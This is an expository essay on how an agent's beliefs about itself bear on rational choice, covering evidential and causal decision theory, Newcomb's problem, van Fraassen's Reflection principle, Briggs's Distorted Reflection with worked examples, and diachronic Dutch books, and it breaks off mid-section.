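# Distorted reflection: how self-knowledge affects rational choice, and when a decision rule can endorse itself

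## How an agent's beliefs about itself enter a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. An agent is anything that has beliefs and aims and acts on them, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Agents are mostly unsure about things outside themselves, such as tomorrow's weather or the price of a house, but they also have beliefs about themselves. They expect to change their minds, guess at what they really want, and predict what they are about to do, and some judge whether their own way of deciding is any good. These beliefs can lead an agent to make a choice that its evidence and aims do not support, or to reject the rule it uses to choose.

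The phrase "distorted reflection" comes from R. A. Briggs's paper *Distorted Reflection* (2009), which takes a much-disputed rule, roughly "trust your future beliefs", and corrects it for the error one expects those beliefs to contain. In that paper the distortion is in a belief, but the term can also apply to choices. A belief about oneself distorts a choice when it moves the choice away from what one's evidence and aims support. Self-doubt need not distort a choice. A driver who mistrusts her reflexes after three glasses of wine has good evidence for her doubt and does well to act on it.

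### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences should follow the rules of probability. A necessary truth gets 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. Suppose someone who has not yet opened the curtains gives 0.3 to dark clouds followed by rain, 0.1 to dark clouds and no rain, 0.1 to rain without dark clouds, and 0.5 to neither. Her credence in rain is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

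An agent's conditional credence, Cr(A | E), is her credence in A on the supposition that E is true. It equals Cr(A & E) divided by Cr(E). If her credence in rain and dark clouds together is 0.3, and her credence in dark clouds is 0.4, then her credence in rain given dark clouds is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75.

Under conditionalization, the rule for learning, an agent who learns E, and nothing stronger, should set her new credence in A to her old credence in A given E. So when she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, her credence in rain should go from 0.4 to 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the procedure into two steps. She first drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Her credences of 0.3 in clouds with rain and 0.1 in clouds without rain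 become 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio stays three to one because seeing clouds gives her no reason to favour one cloudy possibility over the other.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. For example, an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false, so she pays $105 for a certain $100. Because she loses whatever the world is like, many philosophers attribute the loss to her credences and take it as a sign that they are faulty. Critics reply that someone who hates gambling may rightly refuse a bet at a price that her credences make fair. They also object that losing money looks like a practical reason for a rule about belief, when the reason should concern truth.

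### Two ways to compute expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

The choice of probabilities in the average matters a good deal. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has fun instead of studying and 1 if she studies; failing is worth −2 if she has fun and −8 if she studies. Pass or fail, she would rather have had fun, so she concludes that she should not study. She has overlooked that studying changes her odds of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying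 then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

So she needs the probability of passing *if* she studies, and there are two ways to read that "if". She can suppose she learns that she has studied and ask what else she would then expect, or suppose she makes herself study and ask what that would cause.

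Evidential decision theory (EDT) rests on the first reading and uses conditional credences:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and Σ sums over them. In effect, an agent that follows EDT chooses the act whose performance would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) rests on the second reading. The philosopher David Lewis gave this version of it in 1981:

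EU(A) = Σ Cr(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about causally depend on what it does. The agent cannot affect which of these hypotheses is true, so it gives them the same credences whichever act it is evaluating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other versions of CDT, including Robert Stalnaker's, which weights each outcome by the agent's credence that the outcome would come about if the agent performed the act. These versions give the same recommendations in the standard cases. EDT and CDT also agree in the student's case, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

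### Newcomb's problem

The two theories recommend different choices when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause. The best-known case was invented by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with specific numbers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. She has since left, and the agent knows all this.

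| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. An agent that follows EDT weights each payoff by its credence in the corresponding prediction, given the act. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

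An agent that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If its credence that the million is there is *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000, whatever *p* is and whatever the prediction was.

Both calculations are correct, but after more than fifty years of argument people still disagree about which should guide the choice. Those who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Those who favour taking both reply by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent already knows what a well-informed adviser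 would recommend. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but not because they fly business class.

The agent's beliefs about itself enter both calculations. In EDT, Cr(S | A) is Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A), the agent's credence that it will do A. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, its credence in taking one is zero, and the division is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, raise this as a general obstacle for deterministic agents, because in a sufficiently accurate description of such an agent and its surroundings, every act but one has probability zero.

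The CDT formula contains no credence in the act, but an agent's beliefs about itself can still affect *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent named Carl who follows CDT and can work out that he will take both boxes, and that the predictor has very probably foreseen this. His *p* should then be about 0.01, so he expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. This self-knowledge reduces his expected payoff to a small fraction of the million, but it doesn't change his choice, because the $1,000 difference between the options does not depend on *p*. In problems where the difference does depend on *p*, an agent's forecast of its own act can reverse its choice.

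Another variant in the textbook depends on the agent's forecast of its own later choice. The predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent decides, unless the agent pays her $100,000. An agent that follows EDT should pay, because it knows that if it sees the contents it will take both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty, and that taking both is a sign of an empty box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it expects $890,000 if it pays and stays ignorant, and $11,000 if it looks.

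### What an agent can believe about itself

Five sorts of self-directed belief can matter to a choice, and ordinary life has examples of each.

An agent can have beliefs about its future beliefs. Briggs uses the philosopher William Talbott's example of a diner who is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later she will know only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so her credence that she had it on this occasion will be 0.10, and she should write down what she ate if it will matter later.

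An agent can also have beliefs about its present beliefs and preferences, and these can be uncertain. A man reading a menu may be unsure whether he likes oysters or only likes being a person who orders them. The formulas above take credences and utilities as given, but he does not quite know his own.

An agent's beliefs about her future actions also enter a decision. Whether a year's gym membership is worth the money depends mostly on whether the buyer will go, which she has to estimate from what she knows of herself. She uses this estimate of her own conduct the same way she would use an estimate of the chance of rain.

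Beliefs about the rule an agent uses to decide are more general than beliefs about what it will decide on a given day. A buyer who knows that he always ends a haggle by splitting the difference will open with a low offer. If he thinks about it longer, he may conclude that splitting the difference is a bad rule and try to adopt another.

Last, an agent can have beliefs about a successor, someone or something that will act later in its place. For example, a shop owner who is about to hand the shop to a manager has to decide how much to leave to the manager's judgment and how much to fix in advance. Soares and Fallenstein consider the same kind of choice for a programmer writing the decision procedure of an agent that will play against an exact copy of itself. They argue that the programmer should not make the agent use CDT.

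### Two senses of "reflection"

Writers in this field use the word "reflection" for two different things. The first, with a capital R, is a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, which says that one's credence in A, given that one will later have credence *r* in A, should be *r*. One should thus defer to one's future credences as one might defer to an expert. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that critics usually object with cases like that of Ulysses, who could foresee that the sirens' song would derange him.

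In the second sense, which is closer to ordinary English, an agent reflects on its decision rule when it asks whether the rule is a good one to have. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They object to CDT because an agent following it would, given the chance, switch to another rule before meeting future predictors. Some defenders of CDT accept that the agent would switch but don't consider this a defect.

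An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an agent follows CDT, is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence, and has every reason to trust its future credences. It satisfies van Fraassen's principle, but it would still pay to bind itself to taking one box if offered the chance before the prediction. Ulysses might be the reverse case, content with how he makes decisions but quite sure that he should not now adopt the beliefs he will have on Thursday.

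### Beliefs that affect their own truth

All five sorts of belief about oneself share the difficulty that a choice based on them can change whether they are true. By contrast, when a woman takes an umbrella because she expects rain, her choice doesn't affect whether it rains.

Acting on a belief about oneself can make the belief false or make it true. A commuter who is confident of leaving on time has a second coffee and leaves late, but if she had expected to be late, she would have skipped the coffee and left on time. A smoker who expects to relapse sees no point in throwing away his cigarettes, so he keeps them and relapses. If he had expected to hold out, he would have thrown them away and held out. The commuter has no confident belief about when she will leave that stays true once she acts on it. The smoker has two possible beliefs that would each come true, and his evidence about himself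 does not settle which to hold until he has partly made up his mind.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds a "touch of circularity" in EDT because the agent chooses an act by consulting the average utility among those who perform it, and that average seems to presuppose that the acts have already happened. Sjölander answers that the agent's model exists in the agent's mind before the act and helps to cause it. Once everyone has acted, the facts may turn out to match the model. This causal order removes the apparent paradox, but it does not give the commuter a confident belief that will still be true when she reaches the door, or settle which of his two forecasts the smoker should start from.

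## Predicting one's own future beliefs

People often know something about what they will believe later. A juror may expect the defence to win her over, and a man on his way to a party may expect to think, at midnight, that he is fit to drive. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle is the best-known rule for using such forecasts. Write Cr₀ for an agent's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. The rule is then

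Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under Reflection, an agent who is certain that her later credence in A will be r should have credence r already. If she is unsure, her present credence should be the average of the later credences she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives the example of an agent who has credence 0.5 that she will learn F and 0.5 that she will learn not-F. She expects her credence in E to be 0.6 if she learns F and 0.2 if she learns not-F, so her credence in E today should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

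The rule looks right because a later self is usually better placed to judge. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, compares the later self to a weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, a sensible listener does the same, because the forecaster has all the listener's information and more, and the listener trusts her reasoning. A later self normally remembers what the agent knows now, has learned something since, and reasons no worse. A woman who is sure that tomorrow's newspaper will convince her that her bank is failing should therefore already believe it today. Van Fraassen also argued, more formally, that an agent who violates Reflection will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

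### Six kinds of counterexample

Briggs sorts the cases against Reflection into six types.

David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. An agent becomes certain that she is about to take it, so she is certain that her credence in being able to fly will soon be 0.99. Reflection then requires her credence to be 0.99 now, even though taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly.

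Talbott's spaghetti example shows how forgetting causes trouble for Reflection. A diner eating spaghetti tonight will later forget what she ate and assign a probability of only 0.10 to having eaten it. Under Reflection, she should already assign that probability tonight, while she is looking at the plate.

In Frank Arntzenius's case, monks escort a traveller to the city of Shangri-la by a route chosen with a fair coin. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and arrives with glorious memories of them. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and the monks then replace her memories of the sea with the same memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads. On the mountain path she can see where she is, but she knows that once she arrives she will think it only 50% likely that she came this way, since she would have these memories on either route. According to Reflection, she should lower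 her credence to 0.5 while she is still in the mountains.

In Patrick Maher's case, an agent is 90% certain that a magician named Persi knows how a fair coin has landed. She also knows that he is eloquent enough to persuade her completely that he knows. If he reports heads, she will become certain of heads. Reflection therefore requires her to be certain of heads today, on the supposition that she will be certain of it later. But she shouldn't be certain on that supposition, because there is a 10% chance that Persi is guessing.

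Luc Bovens imagines a scientist in a small town who believes she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs adds the example of an agnostic who is considering a doctoral programme where every professor holds that one may choose what to believe. She is fairly sure that four or five years there would make her a theist, but she does not regard enrolling as evidence that God exists.

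In Shangri-la, unlike in the case of Ulysses and the sirens, nobody tampers with the traveller's mind if she takes the mountain route. Her memories are genuine and she reasons correctly on arrival. She loses her certainty only because she can't distinguish her memories from the ones the monks would have given her. An agent can therefore have reason to discount her later beliefs even if she doesn't expect her memory or reasoning to fail.

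### When to defer completely

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock responded to such cases by treating Reflection as a true description of a mildly idealized agent, whom they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a hypothesis, but he corrects each error once he notices it, and he expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates. He can therefore adopt his expected future credence today. Briggs objects that most people know of faults in themselves that they can't correct, so copying Joe would be as unwise as copying the angels' policy of never apologizing. Reflection is also bad advice for an agent who thinks she might suffer a mishap, even if she never does, and it is hard to see what is wrong with admitting that one is fallible.

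Other philosophers kept the rule but restricted it. Ned Hall limited it to agents who expect to receive true evidence and respond to it rationally, Simon Evnine to those who know their beliefs will improve, and Elga to those who trust their future memory and judgment. Briggs's Qualified Reflection is meant to capture all three restrictions precisely enough to use in proofs.

Let B₁, B₂, … Bₙ be the things the agent might learn between now and the later time, each of them the whole of what she would learn. Briggs makes three idealizing assumptions. The agent knows her own present credences exactly. The Bs exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. And she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to respond to evidence. Under these assumptions she should satisfy Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r provided that, for every B,

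(i) Cr₀(Cr₀(A | B) = Cr₁(A | B)) = 1

(ii) Cr₀(B | Cr₁(B) = 1) = 1

The provisos are that she is certain (i) that she will conditionalize, at least as far as A is concerned, and (ii) that whatever she learns will be true.

The derivation is short. Exactly one of the Bs is true, and by (ii) she is certain that it is the one she will learn, so her credence that she will learn a given B equals her credence in that B. By (i), if she learns B, her later credence in A will be Cr₀(A | B). To suppose that her later credence in A will be r is therefore to suppose that the true B is one of those for which Cr₀(A | B) = r. Let G be the set of those Bs. Then, summing over G,

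Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = Σ Cr₀(A | B) Cr₀(B) / Σ Cr₀(B) = r × Σ Cr₀(B) / Σ Cr₀(B) = r

For example, the woman behind the curtains in the previous section has a credence of 0.4 in dark clouds. Her credence in rain will be 0.75 if she sees them and 1/6 if she doesn't. If she supposes that her later credence in rain will be 0.75, she can infer that there are dark clouds, and her credence in rain given dark clouds is 0.75. The weighted average of her possible later credences is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4, which is her credence in rain before she looks.

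Jonathan Weisberg had already proved a very similar result in 2007. By Briggs's account, Weisberg needed the stronger assumption that the agent is certain she will still know her own credences exactly after learning. Weisberg also found that van Fraassen's argument that conditionalization entails Reflection fails to distinguish the opinions an agent might in fact come to hold from those she thinks she might come to hold. An agent may be about to conditionalize correctly and still suspect that someone has put the drug LSQ in her coffee. That suspicion alone exempts her from Reflection, which is why both provisos concern what she is certain of rather than what will happen.

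Most of the counterexamples now fall outside the rule. An agent who expects to take LSQ violates (i) if it makes people believe more than their evidence warrants, and (ii) if it works by planting false beliefs that would justify a belief in flying. The diner and the traveller violate (i) because they expect to end up less confident than their present evidence, properly retained, would support. The agent who will listen to Persi also violates (i), because she expects to treat his report as conclusive when it isn't. The agnostic should defer to her future beliefs if she thinks the doctoral programme would make her sensitive to real evidence she had been missing, but she needn't if she thinks it would spoil her judgment.

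The small-town scientist is a harder case. She expects to conditionalize and expects her evidence to be true, so she satisfies both provisos. Her credence in her hypothesis should therefore be 0.01 now, on the supposition that it will fall to 0.01. This seems wrong to Bovens's sympathizers, because expecting evidence against a hypothesis is not the same as having it, and they think she should stand by her work until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs accepts the conclusion and argues that it is easier to accept than it looks.

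A calculation supports Briggs here. Suppose the scientist is 90% confident in her hypothesis and also 90% confident that her credence in it will fall to 0.01. Then her credence that both are true must be at least 0.8. By her own estimate, the hypothesis is true in at least eight-ninths of the cases in which she comes to doubt it, so she can't also think that the doubt would be justified. She can think that she is the exception among small-town scientists and will keep her confidence. Or she can think that something will fool her, but then she is no longer certain that she will respond properly to true evidence. If she accepts that she will probably have good reason to doubt, the fate of other people's discoveries is already evidence about her own. Briggs grants that she may have practical reasons to be more confident than her evidence allows, since scientific careers may depend on such confidence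 and science may benefit from it.

Some philosophers would say that this discussion mistakes the point of the principle. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) accepts the general view that Reflection, as a rule about whose authority to accept, does not apply to non-ideal agents. It instead defends the principle as an account of what people do when they avow a belief. Reflection may well survive the counterexamples on that reading, but it does not help an agent decide how far to rely on a forecast of her own beliefs.

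### Correcting for expected error

Few people are certain that they will conditionalize. An agent with any doubt about this violates proviso (i), so Qualified Reflection does not apply to her. Briggs therefore asks how far an agent should depart from Reflection when she expects to make errors of a certain size.

Let each W be the conjunction of one possible B with the proposition that her later credence in A is r. In the situation that W describes, her later credence will be r, but by her present lights A would deserve a credence of Cr₀(A | W). The difference, r − Cr₀(A | W), is her error in that situation. Her expected departure from conditionalizing on true evidence, Dᵣ, is the average of these errors, weighted by how likely each situation is given that her later credence is r:

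Dᵣ = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

Dᵣ is positive if she expects a later credence of r to be too high and negative if she expects it to be too low. Distorted Reflection is the rule

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

To prove it, split the sum in Dᵣ into two parts. The part with r in it is r × Σ Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r). The Ws exclude one another and together make up the proposition that Cr₁(A) = r, so their credences sum to the denominator, and this part is just r. In the other part, Cr₀(A | W) × Cr₀(W) is Cr₀(A & W), and summing this over the Ws gives Cr₀(A & Cr₁(A) = r). Divided by Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r), that is Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r). So

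Dᵣ = r − Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r)

and rearranging gives Distorted Reflection. The proof needs the conditional credences to exist, but it doesn't need either of the two provisos.

A rule that no agent with coherent credences can break may seem empty. Someone who thinks that LSQ reveals suppressed truths about human flight can set Dᵣ to zero, conclude from her forecast that she can very probably fly, and satisfy Distorted Reflection perfectly. Briggs agrees that it is simply a consequence of the probability calculus, and defends it by comparison with Bayes's theorem, which is one too:

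Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

A doctor may know how common a disease is, how common positive tests are, and how often people with the disease test positive. Bayes's theorem gives her no new information, but it lets her calculate from these figures how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease. Few people have a ready opinion about how likely A is, given that they will have credence 0.8 in it next week, but they may well have opinions about what they could learn by then and how badly they would overreact to it. If the later belief has no bearing on A once the evidence is known, as is typical, Cr₀(A | W) is just Cr₀(A | B), and they too can calculate the answer from opinions they already have.

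This seems a fair defence of the formula, but its result then depends on the agent's estimate of her own error, and she can't use a theorem to find out that the estimate is bad.

The correction also depends on r, because some later credences are more suspicious than others. Careful reasoning could easily lead someone to a credence of 0.45 in a scientific hypothesis that is hard to test, but a credence of 1 is more likely to come from overconfidence. Outside highly idealized circumstances, nobody deserves deference regardless of what they say. Elga would defer to his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had lost her mind, and he would conclude the same about himself.

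Dᵣ can be near zero even for an agent who doesn't trust herself at all. If she expects large errors but has no idea in which direction, the positive terms cancel the negative ones, and she should obey Reflection almost exactly. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence of the evidence and thinks it explains Rational Joe.

### The magician and the drug

In the magician's case the later credence is certainty, so r = 1. If Persi reports heads, he is 90% likely to know, 5% likely to be guessing correctly and 5% likely to be guessing wrongly, so the agent's credence in heads given his report should be 0.95. The probability that he reports heads, and so convinces her, is 0.5. Then

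D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05

and on the supposition that she will be certain of heads, her credence in heads should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Briggs checks that the answer doesn't depend on how finely one describes the evidence. Suppose Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing and slowly when he knows, but the agent will believe him either way. A quick report of heads has a probability of 0.05 and warrants a credence of 0.5. A slow one has a probability of 0.45 and warrants a credence of 1. So D₁ = [(1 − 0.5) × 0.05 + (1 − 1) × 0.45] / 0.5, which is 0.05 again. In the first version she is sure to overreact slightly to a report of heads, while in this one she will probably react correctly but may overreact badly.

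For the drug, Briggs considers an agent who thinks that no possible evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, and that believing she can fly doesn't affect whether she can. Her expected error is then 0.99 − Cr₀(F), where F is the proposition that she can fly. The corrected credence is 0.99 − [0.99 − Cr₀(F)] = Cr₀(F), so the forecast rightly makes no difference. The diner's forecast also makes no difference. If she is 0.99 sure that she is eating spaghetti, her error at a later credence of 0.10 is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89, and subtracting that from 0.10 gives 0.99 again.

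The drug becomes more interesting if there is some evidence, however unlikely, that would justify the belief. Call it Bₓ. Perhaps God descends from the clouds and announces in a booming voice that the agent can fly. Given Bₓ her credence in F should be 0.99, and given anything else it should be 0.001. She is sure that she will conditionalize, but also that LSQ would make her believe Bₓ whether or not it was true. Let Q be the proposition that she takes the drug, and suppose that Q and Bₓ have no bearing on each other. At r = 0.99 the expected departure is

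D = 0.989 × Cr₀(not-Bₓ & Q) / [Cr₀(not-Bₓ & Q) + Cr₀(Bₓ)]

The factor 0.989 is her error if only the drug has convinced her (0.99 − 0.001). The fraction is the probability that only the drug has convinced her, given that something has.

Suppose her credence in Bₓ is 0.001, so her present credence in F is about 0.002. If she gives the drug a probability of 0.1, the fraction is 0.0999 / 0.1009, D is about 0.979, and the corrected credence is about 0.011. If she gives it a probability of only 0.001, the fraction is almost exactly one half, D is about 0.494, and the corrected credence is about 0.496. In both cases, she forecasts that she will be almost sure she can fly. That forecast is nearly worthless as evidence when the drug is a hundred times more likely than the announcement, but very strong evidence when the two are about equally likely.

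### Choosing with a corrected forecast

Briggs's cases concern what to believe. The following example, which is not Briggs's, adds a bet to the magician's case to show how the correction can change a choice.

Someone will sell tickets that pay $1 if the coin landed heads. Before the sale, the agent will hear Persi report how the coin landed. If he reports heads, she will be certain of heads and will pay $0.97 for a ticket. If he reports tails, she will buy nothing. She can decide now whether to leave herself free to buy or to prevent herself from buying, for instance by giving her wallet to a friend.

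Under plain Reflection, if she will later be certain of heads, the ticket is worth its full dollar. Leaving herself free to buy it has an expected value of 0.5 × ($1.00 − $0.97) = +$0.015, so she should keep her wallet. With the corrected credence of 0.95, the ticket is worth only $0.95 when she would buy it. Leaving herself free then has an expected value of 0.5 × ($0.95 − $0.97) = −$0.01, so she should hand over her wallet, even if she has to pay up to a cent to do so.

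The answer depends on the price.

| Price of the ticket | Value of staying free, plain Reflection | Value of staying free, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $0.97 | +$0.015 | −$0.010 |
| $0.95 | +$0.025 | $0 |
| $0.80 | +$0.100 | +$0.075 |

At $0.80 she should keep her wallet. Her later self is just as overconfident as before, but will have heard Persi, and so will still do better than her sober present self. If she decides now, she can either buy no ticket, which gains her nothing, or order one whatever Persi says, which loses $0.30 on average.

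If Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing, she has a better option even when the ticket costs $0.97. She can tell her friend to release the money only after a slow report of heads. This happens with probability 0.45, and the ticket is then certain to pay, so her expected profit is 0.45 × $0.03 = $0.0135. Describing the evidence more finely doesn't change D₁, but it can help her find a better way to bind herself.

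### Information that the later self will lack

Elga argues against simply exempting cases of forgetting from Reflection, because a forgetful future self may still have good judgment, and her opinion should still guide the agent. If Elga had secretly seeded the clouds and a forecaster who didn't know this gave a 5% chance of rain, he would neither adopt her forecast nor ignore her. He would consider what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding.

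He proposes that an agent who trusts her future judgment should treat her later self the same way. If P is her present probability function, P′ is one that she may have later, and X is whatever she knows now and would then have lost, the rule for any proposition H is

P(H | I will have P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga calls someone an expert if one adopts their opinions as they stand, and a guru if one adopts their opinions after adding one's own extra information. The diner's later self gives spaghetti a probability of 0.10, but her probability for it given a vivid experience of eating it is close to 1, so the present diner, who has that experience, can still be confident. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, attempts something similar by pairing van Fraassen's forward-looking principle, which he takes to be about learning, with a backward-looking one about forgetting and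 other changes for the worse.

People can also lose information by losing track of time. In another of Elga's cases, a traveller without a watch is 50% confident that her train will come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes she won't know whether the hour is up, and her confidence will have fallen to, say, 40%. She can foresee this at the start, but it gives her no reason to lower her confidence now. Her present credence should match the credence she will have after fifty-five minutes *conditional on* exactly fifty-five minutes having passed.

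These repairs presuppose that the agent trusts her later judgment, but an agent can satisfy a rule of this kind toward a later self who deserves no trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues show this in *Deference Done Better* (2021) for New Reflection, a close relative of Elga's rule. Under New Reflection, one adopts the opinions an expert would have if she learned exactly what her own opinions were. Their example has two possibilities, say that a coin landed heads or that it landed tails. If it landed heads, the later self will have credence 0.2 in heads, and if it landed tails, she will have credence 0.8 in heads. The present agent is undecided. If she supposes that her later credence will be 0.2, she infers heads, and so would her later self if she learned that her credence was 0.2. The agent therefore satisfies New Reflection, yet if she lets her later self bet on the coin, she will lose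 every time. Briggs's Dᵣ shows the problem, since at a later credence of 0.2 the expected departure is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

### Leaving decisions to a later self

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test of deference, called Value. An agent defers to someone if, for every decision she might face, she considers using that person's credences at least as good as using her own. They prove that this is true exactly when she expects the person's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

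Value and Reflection coincide when the later self will know her own credences. The agent in the magician's case violates Reflection, and she would rather not leave the decision about the $0.97 ticket to her later self. Value and Reflection can differ when the later self may not know her own credences. Zollman and Dorst describe an agent who will learn that a fair coin landed heads if it did, and whose credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it landed tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her credence now is 0.5, so she violates Reflection. She can't infer tails tomorrow from the fact that she is still undecided, because if the coin landed tails she won't be sure that she is undecided.

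She might try to obey Reflection by raising her credence in heads to 0.75 today. But then, if the coin landed tails, she would remain at 0.75, and her expected future credence would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. If she kept raising her credence to match, she would stop only when she was certain that a fair coin would land heads. She might instead resolve to disregard any news of heads and stay at 0.5 whatever happens. That satisfies Reflection but throws away information. Zollman and Dorst think she would do best to learn to infer tails from her own indecision. If she can't, they argue, violating Reflection may be better than ignoring the news. Tomorrow she will either have the credences she has today or be certain of the truth, so she loses nothing by leaving any decision to her later self.

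This exception to Reflection is narrow. If the agent knows that she reliably acts on her credences, she can discover them by watching what she does, and Zollman and Dorst conclude that her violation should then disappear. Bronfman raises a related objection to the formal arguments for Reflection, which assume that agents have perfect access to their own beliefs. The intuitive case for deferring to a better-informed later self does not include this assumption, and Bronfman would replace the assumption with one about trusting oneself.

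*Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (2025) compares two versions of Reflection for agents whose credences are not exact numbers, and argues that agents who are certain they will conditionalize should satisfy the stricter one. It derives both versions from the idea that an agent defers to a state of belief if they consider it better for making decisions.

An agent may also trust someone on some questions and not on others. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Value and Reflection are no longer equivalent when restricted to a single question, even for an expert who knows what her own opinions are. *Local Trust*, a forum post, illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. The patient may prefer the doctor's figure to her own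 earlier guess and still improve on it by using what she knows about her own medical history. Similarly, the man at the party can trust his midnight self about who came and whether it has started to rain, but not about whether he is fit to drive, so he can give his car keys to the host before his first drink.

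## Whether a guaranteed loss shows incoherence or only self-doubt

Van Fraassen's formal argument for Reflection was a diachronic Dutch book, in which the agent makes some bets now and others later. The counterexamples in the previous section don't explain what is wrong with this argument. David Lewis had devised nearly the same bets to defend conditionalization, which most philosophers in this debate want to keep. If the bets lead to a false conclusion about Reflection, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them about conditionalization.

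### One set of bets, two conclusions

A woman is thinking of buying a house with an old roof. Tomorrow a surveyor will look for stains in the attic, and her credence that he will find some is 0.5. Her credence that the roof leaks, given stains, is 0.4. But if he finds stains, her credence in a leak will be 0.6, which violates conditionalization. A bookie who knows this offers her three bets, using tickets that pay $1 if the roof leaks.

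1. Today she sells the bookie a ticket for $0.40. If there are no stains, the sale is off and she returns the money.
2. Today she also bets on the stains. She wins $0.10 if there are some and loses $0.10 if there are none.
3. Tomorrow, if the surveyor finds stains, she buys a ticket for $0.60.

Each bet is fair by the credences she has when she makes it, but the bookie gains $0.10 whether or not there are stains. If there are stains, she has sold a ticket for $0.40 and bought one like it for $0.60, so she loses $0.20 whether or not the roof leaks, and wins back $0.10 on the second bet. If there are no stains, she loses $0.10 on the second bet.

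In general, let *n* be her credence in A given E, *r* the credence in A she will adopt on learning E, and *d* her credence in E. She loses *d*(*r* − *n*), which here is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4). If *r* is less than *n*, the bookie takes the other side of each bet.

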